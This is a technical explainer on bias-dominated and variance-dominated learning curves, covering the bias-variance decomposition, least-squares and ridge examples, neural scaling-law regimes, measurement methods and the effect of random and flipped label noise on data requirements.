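# Bias-dominated and variance-dominated learning curves, and what better training labels gain in each

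## Learning curves and the parts of prediction error

A learning curve plots a model's error on new cases against the number of examples in its training set. Part of this error is bias, which is how far the learning method's predictions, averaged over all the training sets it might receive, are from the correct answer. Another part is variance, which is how much the trained model's predictions change from one training set to another. Noise in the test labels adds error that no model can remove. Training labels usually come from a fallible source, such as a hired annotator or another model. How much a more accurate source would help depends on whether bias or variance is larger, so anyone deciding whether to pay for better labels needs to consider the balance between them.

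### Learning curves and power laws

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives the standard definition of a learning curve. It plots a model's expected loss on new cases from the same distribution as the training data against the training set size n. The loss at each n is averaged over all possible training sets of that size, because any single set can by chance give an unusually low or high loss. Many people who work with neural networks also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training steps. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and the amount of data stays fixed along it.

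Many learning curves roughly follow a power law:

error(n) = c · n^(−a)

The constant c sets the overall level, and a is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log error = log c − a · log n

which is the equation of a straight line in log n, with slope −a. That is why researchers plot learning curves on logarithmic axes: a power law shows up as a line, and its steepness is the exponent. The exponent also gives the price of progress in data. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as many examples, so twice as many when a is 1, four times as many when a is 1/2, and about a thousand times as many when a is 0.1.

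Often the error levels off above zero. The curve is then a constant plus a power law, and on logarithmic axes it bends towards the horizontal. Fitting a straight line to it on those axes gives an exponent that is too small. Viering and Loog advise allowing for such a floor in many problems. Their review also covers exponential curves and curves on which more data makes the error worse, and they conclude that no single shape is universal. A power law often fits, but the fit needs checking in each case.

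### Squared bias, variance and noise

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) is the usual reference for splitting prediction error. Suppose each label is y = f + ε, where f is the true target at some input x and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let h be the prediction at x of a model trained on n examples.

First hold the trained model fixed and average over the noise in the test label:

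E[(y − h)²] = E[(ε + (f − h))²]

= E[ε²] + 2(f − h) · E[ε] + (f − h)²

= σ² + (f − h)²

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. (The test noise must also be independent of the training set, as it is when the test cases are fresh.)

Now let the training set vary. Write h̄ for the average prediction at x over all training sets of size n, and insert it into the remaining term:

E[(h − f)²] = E[((h − h̄) + (h̄ − f))²]

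= E[(h − h̄)²] + 2(h̄ − f) · E[h − h̄] + (h̄ − f)²

= E[(h − h̄)²] + (h̄ − f)²

The cross term vanishes again, this time because deviations from an average cancel out. Putting the two steps together:

expected squared error = σ² + (h̄ − f)² + E[(h − h̄)²]

= noise + squared bias + variance

The second expectation is over training sets of one fixed size, so it covers both which inputs are drawn and the noise in their labels. For a neural network it can also cover the random initial weights, in which case differences between initializations count as variance. The terms are defined for a single input, and averaging each one over inputs gives the figures for the whole model. Geman and colleagues call the squared term "bias", while Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, uses the word for the unsquared difference, which is less confusing.

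For example, if the true value at some input is 10 and five training runs predict 11, 12, 13, 12 and 12, the average prediction is 12, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance of the predictions is 0.4. The five squared errors are 1, 4, 9, 4 and 4, and their mean is 4.4, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Reducing one part often raises the other. Geman and colleagues illustrate this with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of the k training inputs closest to x. If k equals n, the prediction is the mean of all the labels. That mean hardly changes between large training sets, so the variance is tiny, but the bias is large wherever the target differs from its overall mean. If k = 1, the prediction copies a single label, including its noise, so the bias is small and the variance is large. Friedman notes that variance generally falls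 as the training set grows, so with enough data bias can become the larger part.

### Error against labels and error against the truth

Excess error is the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the true target. It equals squared bias plus variance. Ordinary test error uses the distance from the test labels instead. If those labels carry only zero-mean noise, test error is higher than excess error by a constant σ², the variance of that noise.

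Adding a constant to every model's error leaves their ranking unchanged but shrinks the relative differences between them. Suppose σ² is 1, and two models have excess errors of 0.10 and 0.05. Their expected test errors are 1.10 and 1.05. The second model has half the excess error of the first, but its expected test error is less than 5% lower. The constant is also a floor on the learning curve, so a curve drawn from noisy test labels can flatten while the excess error is still falling as a power law.

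Consistent mistakes in the test labels do more damage. They are a risk whenever the teacher, the model or person that supplies the training labels, also labels the test data. The student is the model trained on the teacher's labels, and it should be judged by how close its predictions come to the truth.

If a teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, a student that answers every question correctly scores 90% against those labels. A student that has learned to reproduce all 100 mistakes and answers the rest correctly scores 100%. Collecting more test labels from the same teacher will not correct this ranking.

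The same thing happens with squared error. If the teacher's label is f + b, where b is a fixed error at each input, then averaging over inputs and training runs gives

measured error = excess error − 2E[(h − f) · b] + E[b²]

The last term is the same for every student. The middle term lowers the measured error of any student whose mistakes correlate with the teacher's.

### Least squares as a working model

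Least-squares linear regression has both bias and variance, and is simple enough to work out by hand. It describes each input by d numbers, called features, and predicts the label with a weighted sum of them, using the weights that minimize the squared error on the n training examples. In the fixed-design version, the n inputs stay the same across training runs and only the label noise changes. Excess error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true, noise-free value at those inputs.

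Stack the true values at the n inputs into a vector f and the noise into a vector ε, so that the labels are f + ε. The features can produce only some vectors of predictions, and these form a d-dimensional space (assuming no feature is redundant and d is at most n). Least squares picks the point in that space closest to the labels, which is their orthogonal projection. With Π for the projection, the error of the predictions is

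Π(f + ε) − f = Πε − (f − Πf)

The first piece lies inside the feature space and the second is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add. Dividing by n and averaging over the noise gives

excess error = ‖f − Πf‖²/n + E‖Πε‖²/n = A + dσ²/n

A is the mean square of the part of the target that the features cannot express. The noise has variance σ² in each of n directions, and the projection keeps d of them, so the projected noise has expected squared length dσ², or dσ²/n when averaged over the n points. Because the noise averages to zero, the average prediction over many runs is Πf, so A is the squared bias and dσ²/n is the variance.

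Lecture notes often leave A out. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, assumes that the features can express the target, which makes A zero. Kakade, in *Fixed Design and Least Squares*, allows any target but measures the distance from the best linear fit, so A must be added to get the distance from the truth.

The numbers below are for 10 features, σ² = 1 and A = 0.01, with A held constant as n grows. A does stay constant if the new inputs repeat the pattern of the old ones.

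| Examples n | Squared bias A | Variance dσ²/n | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The first tenfold increase in data removes 82% of the excess error and the last removes 8%. If A were zero, the curve would be a pure power law with exponent 1.

Bach tested the formula with fixed and random inputs in a simulation, using least squares to fit polynomials of degree five to noisy labels from a quadratic target. Averaged over 32 repetitions, the excess error matched dσ²/n at every sample size when he kept the inputs fixed. When he drew the inputs at random and measured error on new ones, the two matched only once n was large enough, so the formula is a poor guide when n is close to d.

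Bach's calculation also shows why the training labels make a bad test. When A is zero, the expected error is σ² + dσ²/n against fresh labels but σ² − dσ²/n against the training labels, because the model has partly fitted their noise.

Ridge regression changes the balance between squared bias and variance. It adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the least-squares objective. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so label noise moves them less. Bach shows that as λ rises from zero, the variance falls from dσ²/n towards zero and the squared bias grows.

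An example with one feature shows when the penalty reduces the excess error. The feature has a mean square of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.1, and σ² is 1. A penalty of λ = 1 halves the fitted coefficient, which cuts the variance from 1/n to 1/(4n) and adds a squared bias of 0.05², or 0.0025. The excess error therefore falls from 0.04 to 0.0125 with 25 examples, but rises from 0.001 to 0.00275 with 1,000.

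So the penalty should shrink as data accumulate. Bach analyses a penalty proportional to 1/√n and gets an upper bound on the excess error that also falls as 1/√n. This is slower than the 1/n rate of plain least squares, but the number of features, d, does not appear in the bound, so it can be the better guarantee when d is large.

### Why classification error is harder to split

The derivation relies on squared error, but many experiments report the share of wrong answers instead, and no split of that measure into bias and variance is generally accepted. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, attributes the disagreement to how the spread of a model's predictions relates to the error that the spread causes. The two are equal under squared error but can differ under other measures, so each proposed definition loses some property that holds under squared error.

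Friedman's analysis of two-class problems shows that bias and variance in probability estimates can leave classification error unchanged. Suppose a model predicts class 1 whenever its estimated probability of class 1 is at least one half. At some input the true probability is 0.9, and three training runs estimate it at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The estimates have a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of about 0.007. But all three runs predict class 1, so each will be wrong on 10% of such cases, the lowest rate possible. Removing the variance would not change the predicted class.

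Variance can even reduce error in classification. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos uses the most frequently predicted class in place of the average prediction. When that class is wrong in a two-class problem, variance lowers the error because the runs that disagree with the majority are right.

The two measures can therefore give very different learning curves for the same method. Friedman simulated nearest-neighbour prediction with 20 inputs, only one of which mattered, and tuned the number of neighbours separately for each measure. Going from 100 to 12,800 training examples reduced the squared error of the probability estimates from 0.165 to 0.083 and classification error from 0.165 to 0.013. He had built the example to make this contrast large, and the contrast depended on the two classes being equally common. When he made one class three times as common as the other,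 classification error fell only from 0.195 to 0.105.

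## What makes a learning curve bias-dominated or variance-dominated

A learning curve is bias-dominated at a given training set size if the squared bias is larger than the variance, and variance-dominated if the variance is larger. The terms describe one learning method at one amount of data. The same method can be variance-dominated with 1,000 examples and bias-dominated with 10,000, and two methods trained on the same 10,000 examples can differ.

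### The crossover

Fixed-design least squares has a squared bias of A, whatever the number of examples, and a variance of dσ²/n. The two are equal when

n = dσ²/A

With 100 features, σ² = 1 and A = 0.05, the variance equals the squared bias at 2,000 examples. It is twice the squared bias at 1,000 examples and a fifth of it at 10,000.

| Examples n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Variance as share of excess error |
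|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 2% |

In this model the last column also gives the steepness of the curve. The slope of log(A + dσ²/n) with respect to log n is minus the variance's share of the excess error, so the local exponent is 0.8 at 500 examples and 0.5 at the crossover. Because the exponent changes with n, extrapolating from a short stretch of the curve is misleading. Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples the excess error halves, from 0.15 to 0.075, which looks like a power law with exponent 0.5. Extending that power law to 100,000 examples predicts an excess error of 0.015, less than a third of the true 0.051.

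Least squares goes from variance-dominated to bias-dominated as the data grow because its number of features stays fixed. Other methods can behave differently. A nearest-neighbour model that copies the noisy label of the single nearest example becomes more variance-dominated with more data, because its bias shrinks while its variance stays at about σ². If the model instead averages over k neighbours and k grows with the number of examples n, the variance shrinks too. For a target with one input and a bounded slope, the squared bias is at most of order (k/n)² and the variance is about σ²/k. If k grows as n^(2/3), both of these terms scale as n^(−2/3), so neither need come to dominate.

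### How model size and regularization move it

Adding features raises d and usually lowers A, and both changes increase the number of examples at which the crossover occurs. If adding 100 features to a model with 100 reduces A from 0.05 to 0.01, the crossover moves from 2,000 examples (100/0.05) to 20,000 (200/0.01). The larger model has lower excess error than the smaller one only with more than 2,500 examples.

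At 10,000 examples, the smaller model is bias-dominated, with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01. The larger model is variance-dominated, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, but it has half the excess error (0.03 versus 0.06). So being variance-dominated doesn't mean a model is too large for its data.

Ridge regression moves the crossover to a smaller number of examples. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1. A penalty of λ = 0.25 then multiplies every fitted coefficient by 1/1.25, or 0.8. In the 100-feature model, this cuts the variance from 100/n to 64/n and raises the squared bias by 0.2², or 0.04, to 0.09. The crossover drops from 2,000 examples to about 710. The penalty lowers the excess error when there are fewer than 900 examples and raises it when there are more.

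Label noise matters too. Halving σ² halves the crossover, to 1,000 examples in the unpenalized model.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited curves

Research on neural scaling laws, the power laws that relate a network's error to its size and its data, has a similar-sounding term with a different meaning. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, call a curve "variance-limited" when it approaches its infinite-data limit as 1/n. If L(n) is the expected test loss of a network of fixed size, averaged over training sets and initial weights, then

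L(n) − L(∞) ∝ 1/n

Bahri and colleagues begin their argument with the training loss. For any fixed weights, this is an average over n examples, so it varies around the loss on the whole population with a variance of order 1/n. This variation shifts the trained weights slightly from where unlimited data would have put them. Averaged over many training sets, the first-order effects cancel because the deviations have mean zero. The second-order effects remain, and they are proportional to the variance, and therefore to 1/n. Bahri and colleagues assume that training and the loss are smooth, but little else about the network or the data. They do not prove the argument rigorously for training on small batches.

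A similar argument applies to width, the number of units in each layer. With the data fixed, an infinitely wide network behaves like a linear model, and the predictions of a network of width w scatter around that limit with a variance of order 1/w. The gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit therefore shrinks as 1/w. A deep network's parameter count grows roughly as w², so the gap shrinks with exponent 1 in width but 1/2 in parameter count. In linear models, the exponent in parameter count is 1.

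A learning curve can be variance-limited without being variance-dominated. In the least-squares example in the table above, the excess error is A + dσ²/n. Subtracting the limit A leaves exactly dσ²/n, so the curve is variance-limited at every n. Yet it is bias-dominated beyond 2,000 examples, and at 100,000 the squared bias makes up 98% of the excess error. The 1/n law describes only the remaining distance to the limit, however high the limit is.

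Bahri and colleagues call the other kind of curve "resolution-limited", and it arises when the model is large enough to fit every training example. Suppose the inputs lie on an m-dimensional manifold, meaning that they vary in only m independent directions, even if each input consists of many more numbers. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example then shrinks as n^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as many examples. The model is correct at the training examples, so if neither it nor the target changes too steeply, its error at the new input is at most proportional to that distance.

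The loss falls faster when the target function is smoother. If the model approximates the target by linear pieces, its error within a piece grows as the square of the distance, so its squared error grows as the fourth power. The loss then falls as n^(−4/m), with an exponent of 0.5 when m is 8 and 0.1 when m is 40. *Precision Machine Learning* derives the same exponent for the number of parameters by counting the cells a network needs if it fits one linear piece in each.

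A resolution-limited learning curve can be variance-dominated. For example, a model might predict by copying the label of the nearest of n training examples, where the inputs are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the target equals the input, and the labels are perfect. Away from the two ends, the nearest example is as likely to lie on the left as on the right, so the average prediction is correct and the bias is zero. The squared error is about 1/(2n²), and all of it is variance due to the random positions of the training inputs.

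### The fitted exponents

Bahri and colleagues tested all four combinations of regime and growing quantity on trained networks. For the variance-limited data curves, they trained networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger data sets, with 20 random training sets for each point. For the variance-limited width curves, they fixed the training set at 100 examples, widened networks with two hidden layers from 64 to 11,585 units, and averaged over 50 initializations after subtracting the infinite-width loss. The resolution-limited experiments used residual networks, a standard design for image recognition. The exponents below are the ones Bahri and colleagues print beside their curves.

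| Regime | What grows | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited | Examples, with a small network | 1 | 0.98 to 1.10 |
| Variance-limited | Width, with few examples | 1 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Resolution-limited | Examples, with a large network | Depends on the data | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Resolution-limited | Width, with many examples | Depends on the data | 0.34 to 0.62 |

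The predicted value of 1 held across data sets, architectures and loss functions. The link between the other exponents and the dimension of the data is less certain. Bahri and colleagues used a randomly initialized network to label artificial inputs of two to nine dimensions. When they trained other networks on those labels, the exponent closely followed 4/m. On standard image data, where they had to estimate the dimension, the relationship was much less clear.

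They also found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, but adding random noise to the images of the similar CIFAR-10 had a strong effect. Noise in the labels can also change exponents, through a different mechanism. Bahri and colleagues think the resolution-limited regime is closer to how people train networks in practice. The journal version, *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), keeps the same four regimes.

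Other researchers now use these exponents to diagnose what limits a model. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained 138 models to fill in masked symbols in text descriptions of molecules. The models had between 393,000 and 603 million parameters. They fitted the loss as a floor plus one power law in parameters and another in data. The exponent for parameters was about 1, which they read as variance-limited. The exponent for data was about 0.54, which they read as resolution-limited, with a data dimension of at least about 7.4 (4/0.54). The ratio of the two exponents was 1.75 (95% interval 1.34 to 2.30). They concluded that the data should grow faster than the model, and that the quality or coverage of their molecules was probably the bottleneck.

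The reading of the parameter exponent is open to doubt. The theory predicts an exponent of 1 in parameters for linear models, but Wadell and colleagues' models are deep networks, for which it predicts 1 in width and therefore about 1/2 in parameters. The fit also left the floor uncertain, and a different floor would change the exponents. Even if both labels are right, it is unclear how much of the models' error is bias, because Wadell and colleagues fitted the total loss and did not measure how predictions vary between training runs.

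### Sampling variance and label-noise variance

"Bias" and "variance" have another meaning in much of the theory of random-feature regression. Random-feature regression passes each input through a layer of fixed random weights and fits only the output weights, usually with a ridge penalty. It is a popular stand-in for a neural network because mathematicians can calculate its error exactly. Many of these calculations hold the training inputs and the random weights fixed and average over only the label noise.

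Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so averaging them over zero-mean label noise gives the prediction from noise-free labels. "Bias" here therefore means all the error that remains with noise-free labels, and "variance" means only the error that label noise adds. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, call this split "semi-classical".

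The classical variance is larger than the semi-classical one because it has two parts:

variance = sampling part + label-noise part

The sampling part is how much the predictions would still differ between training runs after averaging over the label noise. It comes from the draw of inputs and, in a network, from the initial weights. Perfect labels leave it in place. The label-noise part is the rest, and perfect labels remove it. The semi-classical "bias" is the classical squared bias plus the sampling part. (For methods whose predictions are not linear in the labels, averaging over the noise and removing it can give different predictions, so the match is only approximate.)

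In fixed-design least squares the sampling part is zero, because the inputs never change. Random inputs bring it in. Suppose the features are Gaussian, and the part of the target that they cannot express varies independently of them, with mean zero and mean square A. To the fitted coefficients, that part is indistinguishable from label noise. When n is greater than d + 1, the result is

excess error = A + A · d/(n − d − 1) + σ² · d/(n − d − 1)

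The three terms are the squared bias, the sampling part and the label-noise part. With the same 100 features, σ² = 1 and A = 0.05, they come to:

| Examples n | Squared bias | Sampling part | Label-noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 11.1 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

The crossover is now at about 2,200 examples, slightly later than with fixed inputs. Setting σ² to zero removes the last column, but even with these perfect labels, the sampling part is larger than the squared bias when there are fewer than 201 examples. So a model can be variance-dominated without its labels being at fault. In this example the sampling part is only A/σ², or a twentieth, of the label-noise part, but the ratio would be larger for a model that misses more of the target or has cleaner labels.

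The same curve can therefore get different names from different researchers. These are the descriptions of least squares with random inputs at 10,000 examples:

| Usage | What "variance" refers to | Description at 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | All differences between training runs | Bias-dominated |
| Bahri and colleagues | A 1/n approach to the infinite-data limit | Variance-limited |
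| Random-feature theory | Error added by label noise | "Bias" larger than "variance" |

With 110 examples, variance is the larger part under both the classical and semi-classical definitions, but the bias is 0.05 under the classical definition and 0.61 under the semi-classical one.

### Networks that fit every label

A perfect fit to the training data, often taken as a sign of high variance, is a poor guide to a neural network's variance. As Adlam and Pennington recount, large networks can fit even purely random labels, yet the same networks predict well on new cases when trained on real labels. Later theory confirmed that both bias and variance can fall as a model grows beyond the size it needs to fit its training set. In that range, a larger network can have an earlier crossover, the reverse of what dσ²/n suggests. Adlam and Pennington note that Geman and colleagues had already seen variance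 eventually decrease with width in 1992, and had attributed it to a quirk of the optimization.

The definitions still apply to such networks, because they depend on predictions for new inputs and not on training error. They also apply to double descent, in which a growing model's test error can fall, rise steeply to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can just fit every training label), and then fall again. The table above shows one side of such a peak along a learning curve. As n decreases towards d + 1, there are barely enough examples to determine the coefficients, so small chance differences in the training set change them greatly. The squared bias stays at 0.05 throughout, so the peak is due entirely to variance, and it appears even with perfect labels.

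Adlam and Pennington found the same pattern in random-feature regression. They calculated the error in the limit where the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width all grow in proportion. They traced the pattern to particular sources by splitting the variance into terms for the sampled inputs, the label noise, the initial weights and the interactions between them.

An interaction is variance that two sources produce together and neither produces alone. Suppose the initial weights contribute a random factor of +1 or −1 to a prediction, the training data contribute another, and the prediction is their product. Averaging over either source gives zero, whatever the value of the other. Yet the prediction has a variance of 1, all of it interaction. An older method splits variance one source at a time, and its result depends on which source comes first. In this example, one order leads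 to attributing all the variance to the weights, and the other to attributing it all to the data. Adlam and Pennington show that the same ambiguity had led to conflicting explanations of the double-descent peak, as "variance due to optimization" or as "variance due to sampling".

Adlam and Pennington's own decomposition does not depend on the order of the sources of randomness. Its bias term falls steadily as the network widens and stays finite at the threshold. Without a ridge penalty, two other terms become infinite there: the interaction of inputs and initial weights, and the interaction of inputs, initial weights and label noise. The first is present even with perfect labels, so label noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it. The semi-classical "bias" includes this first term, so it also becomes infinite at the threshold. Adlam and Pennington regard this as a conflict with the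 usual meaning of "bias".

Label noise has no effect on its own in their model, only in combination with the inputs. If the noise stays the same while the inputs vary, its effects average out. Both infinite terms involve the inputs and the weights together, so averaging over either the inputs or the weights removes the peak. In practice, this means averaging the predictions of networks with different initial weights (an ensemble) or of networks trained on different samples of the data (bagging).

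Initial weights can also add variance away from the peak. Atanasov and colleagues (2022) study when finite width begins to limit a network's performance in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. They compare "lazy" networks, whose weights barely change in training, with "rich" ones, which learn new internal features. A lazy network acts much like a linear model with fixed random features. It can be described by a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. At finite width, the kernel depends on the initial weights, and its variance is of order 1/width.

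Earlier work that Atanasov and colleagues review found that lazy networks of finite width are generally less accurate than infinitely wide ones. Variance from the initial weights contributes to the error when the width is comparable to the number of examples. Atanasov and colleagues expected rich networks to do better than lazy ones, and their experiments confirmed it. When variance from the initial weights limits a network's accuracy, better labels would not reduce that variance, but a wider network or an ensemble would.

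### Measuring the regime

The most direct method is to split the available data into K disjoint training sets of n examples each, train a model on each one, and compare the models' predictions on the same new inputs. The spread of the predictions estimates the variance, and the distance between their average and the truth estimates the bias. Only the bias estimate needs test labels.

With few runs, the calculation needs a small correction because the average of K predictions is slightly random. On average, its squared distance from the truth overstates the squared bias by variance/K. In the earlier example, five runs predict 11, 12, 13, 12 and 12 when the truth is 10. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 instead of K raises the estimated variance from 0.4 to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5/5 from the apparent squared bias of 4 leaves 3.9. The two estimates still add up to the mean squared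 error of 4.4.

Training on K disjoint sets of n examples shows which regime the model is in at n examples, but not at the full K · n. A model that is variance-dominated on a tenth of the data may be bias-dominated on all of it, so one has to repeat the estimates at several sizes and extrapolate. Overlapping training sets allow a larger n, but they make the runs more alike, so the estimated variance is too low. Errors in the test labels distort the estimated bias, just as they distort test error.

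Repeating the training with new random seeds on the same data is easier and much more common, but it captures only the variance from the initial weights and the order of the examples. Any error the runs share looks like bias, including error that comes from the chance makeup of the training set and from its label errors. Least squares is the extreme case because it has a single solution for each training set. Repeated seeds would show no variance at all, even at 500 examples, where variance makes up 80% of the excess error in the first table.

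An ensemble gives the same information through its error. If K models come from independent training runs, the average of their predictions has an expected squared error of squared bias + variance/K. Comparing this with the error of a single model gives

variance = (single-model error − ensemble error) · K/(K − 1)

In the least-squares example with 1,000 examples per model, a single model has an excess error of 0.15 and an average of ten has 0.06. Multiplying the difference of 0.09 by 10/9 gives the variance, 0.1. Independent zero-mean noise in the test labels raises both errors equally, so it cancels in the subtraction but remains in the bias estimate, which is the measured error minus the variance. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds shows only the benefit of averaging over initial weights, so it misses the same variance that repeated seeds miss.

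None of these comparisons separates the label-noise part of the variance from the sampling part. A further experiment can measure the label-noise part as the spread between runs that keep the same inputs and seeds but draw new labels each time, for example from different annotators. This spread excludes labeling errors that recur in every run, so a labeling model that always gives the same label to the same input would appear to have no label noise.

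### Repeated answers from one language model

Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model many times, but they can ask it the same question many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated answers to test whether models fail consistently or erratically. In most of their tests, the researchers collected at least 30 answers per question, with a new random seed for each answer and, on multiple-choice questions, new worked examples in the prompt. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

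Their main measure splits cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They repeated the multiple-choice analysis with two other losses, including the share of wrong answers, and found similar patterns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions and programming.

Variance made up more of the error on questions that led the models to reason for longer. These questions were also harder, but difficulty did not fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning had a much higher variance share and about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their variance share fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.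 A better model can therefore be more variance-dominated, as in the least-squares example with added features.

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of science problems and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change, as the formula for ensembles predicts.

This variance is different from the variance in a learning curve. Hägele and colleagues point out that the classical analysis retrains the model, whereas theirs keeps one trained model and varies the prompt and the sampled answer. Any accidental effects of training are then fixed in the model's weights and count as bias. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and one trained model always answers 12, while a second model, trained on another sample of the same data, always answers 8. Questioning either model repeatedly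 would give a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Across the two models, however, the average answer is correct and all of the error is variance. If noisy training labels caused the difference between the models, cleaner labels could remove it, but no one could discover that by questioning a single model repeatedly.

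## Random label noise and how it slows learning

Random label noise consists of errors that occur independently on each example, with no pattern other than their rate. An annotator who hits the wrong key on one example in twenty produces such noise. A learner can average these errors out by pooling many examples, so the noise increases the amount of data the learner needs.

How much extra data label noise requires depends on which part of the learning curve it changes. If the noise only raises the constant c in c · n^(−a), a fixed multiple of the data makes up for it. If it lowers the exponent a, that multiple grows as the target error falls. If it adds a floor, no amount of data can bring the error below that floor.

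### Noise in a linear learner

Least squares, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averaging are all linear in the labels. Their prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights wᵢ that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. If each label is the true value plus an error, yᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ, the prediction is

Σ wᵢyᵢ = Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ wᵢεᵢ

The first sum on the right is the prediction from correct labels. The second averages to zero if the errors have mean zero, so the bias does not change. If the errors are also independent with variance σ², the second sum adds σ² · Σ wᵢ² to the variance.

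The variance from label noise shrinks faster the more widely the learner spreads its weights over the training labels. The squared weights add up to 1/k for an average over k neighbours, and to d/n on average for least squares with d parameters and n examples. Multiplying by the noise variance σ² gives variances of σ²/k and dσ²/n.

The independence of the label errors matters as much as their zero mean. If every label had the same error, averaging a million labels would not reduce it. The argument is also only approximate when the learner uses the labels to choose k or the ridge penalty, because the weights on the labels then depend on the noise.

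### Flipped labels

Noise in yes-or-no labels can't have mean zero, because a label of +1 can only be wrong in one direction. Suppose the true label y is +1 or −1 and each label flips with probability η. The observed label then has mean

(1 − η) · y + η · (−y) = (1 − 2η) · y

Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − (1 − 2η)², which equals 4η(1 − η). Dividing every label by 1 − 2η restores the correct mean and leaves zero-mean noise with variance

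4η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η)²

The last column below shows how many examples least squares with 100 features needs to reduce the variance from this noise to 0.01.

| Flip rate η | Mean label when the truth is +1 | Noise variance after rescaling | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.56 | 5,600 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.78 | 17,800 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 5.25 | 52,500 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 24 | 240,000 |

Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the flip rate by four and the data requirement by about 43.

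Without the rescaling, predictions approach (1 − 2η)y, giving a squared bias of 4η², or 0.16 at a flip rate η of 20%. Cross-entropy loss on correct test labels also levels off above zero. With unlimited noisy data, a model learns to give the correct class a probability of 1 − η, so the loss approaches −ln(1 − η), or 0.22 at the same flip rate.

The share of wrong answers has no such floor, because shrinking a prediction towards zero doesn't change its sign. This holds even where the true class is uncertain. If the true probability of +1 at some input is p, the probability of observing +1 is η + (1 − 2η)p, and

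observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2η) · (p − 1/2)

As long as the flip rate η is below 50%, the true and observed probabilities are on the same side of one half, so the best class is unchanged. With 20% flips, for example, a true probability of 0.7 becomes an observed probability of 0.62. The learner needs more data to distinguish 0.62 from one half, but it can still do so with enough data. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% they point to the wrong class. With K classes and flips spread evenly over the wrong ones, the limit is (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes.

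Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express the cost of flips as a loss of effective sample size: n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. At 20% flips, that is 36% of n. They start from a corrected loss that they credit to Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues' *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). If ℓ(y) is a prediction's loss when the label is y, and the observed label is ỹ, the corrected loss is

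[(1 − η) · ℓ(ỹ) − η · ℓ(−ỹ)]/(1 − 2η)

The corrected loss, averaged over the label flips, equals the loss on the true label. Suppose the flip rate η is 20% and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A right answer then has a corrected loss of −1/3 when the label is correct and 4/3 when it has flipped, which averages to zero. The correction removes the bias but increases the spread of the losses, which produces the factor (1 − 2η)².

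For least squares on rescaled labels, that factor understates the effect of label noise when the clean labels are nearly certain. If the true label at an input has mean m, a clean label has variance 1 − m² and a rescaled noisy label has variance 1/(1 − 2η)² − m². With 20% flips, the noisy variance is 2.8 times the clean variance if both classes are equally likely, and 5.9 times if one class has 90% probability.

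### Unequal flip rates

The two classes often have different error rates. An annotator looking for a rare defect may miss many real cases and raise few false alarms. Let η₊ be the share of true +1 labels that flip and η₋ the share of true −1 labels that do. The probability of observing +1 is then

(1 − η₊) · p + η₋ · (1 − p)

which is above one half only when

p > (1/2 − η₋)/(1 − η₊ − η₋)

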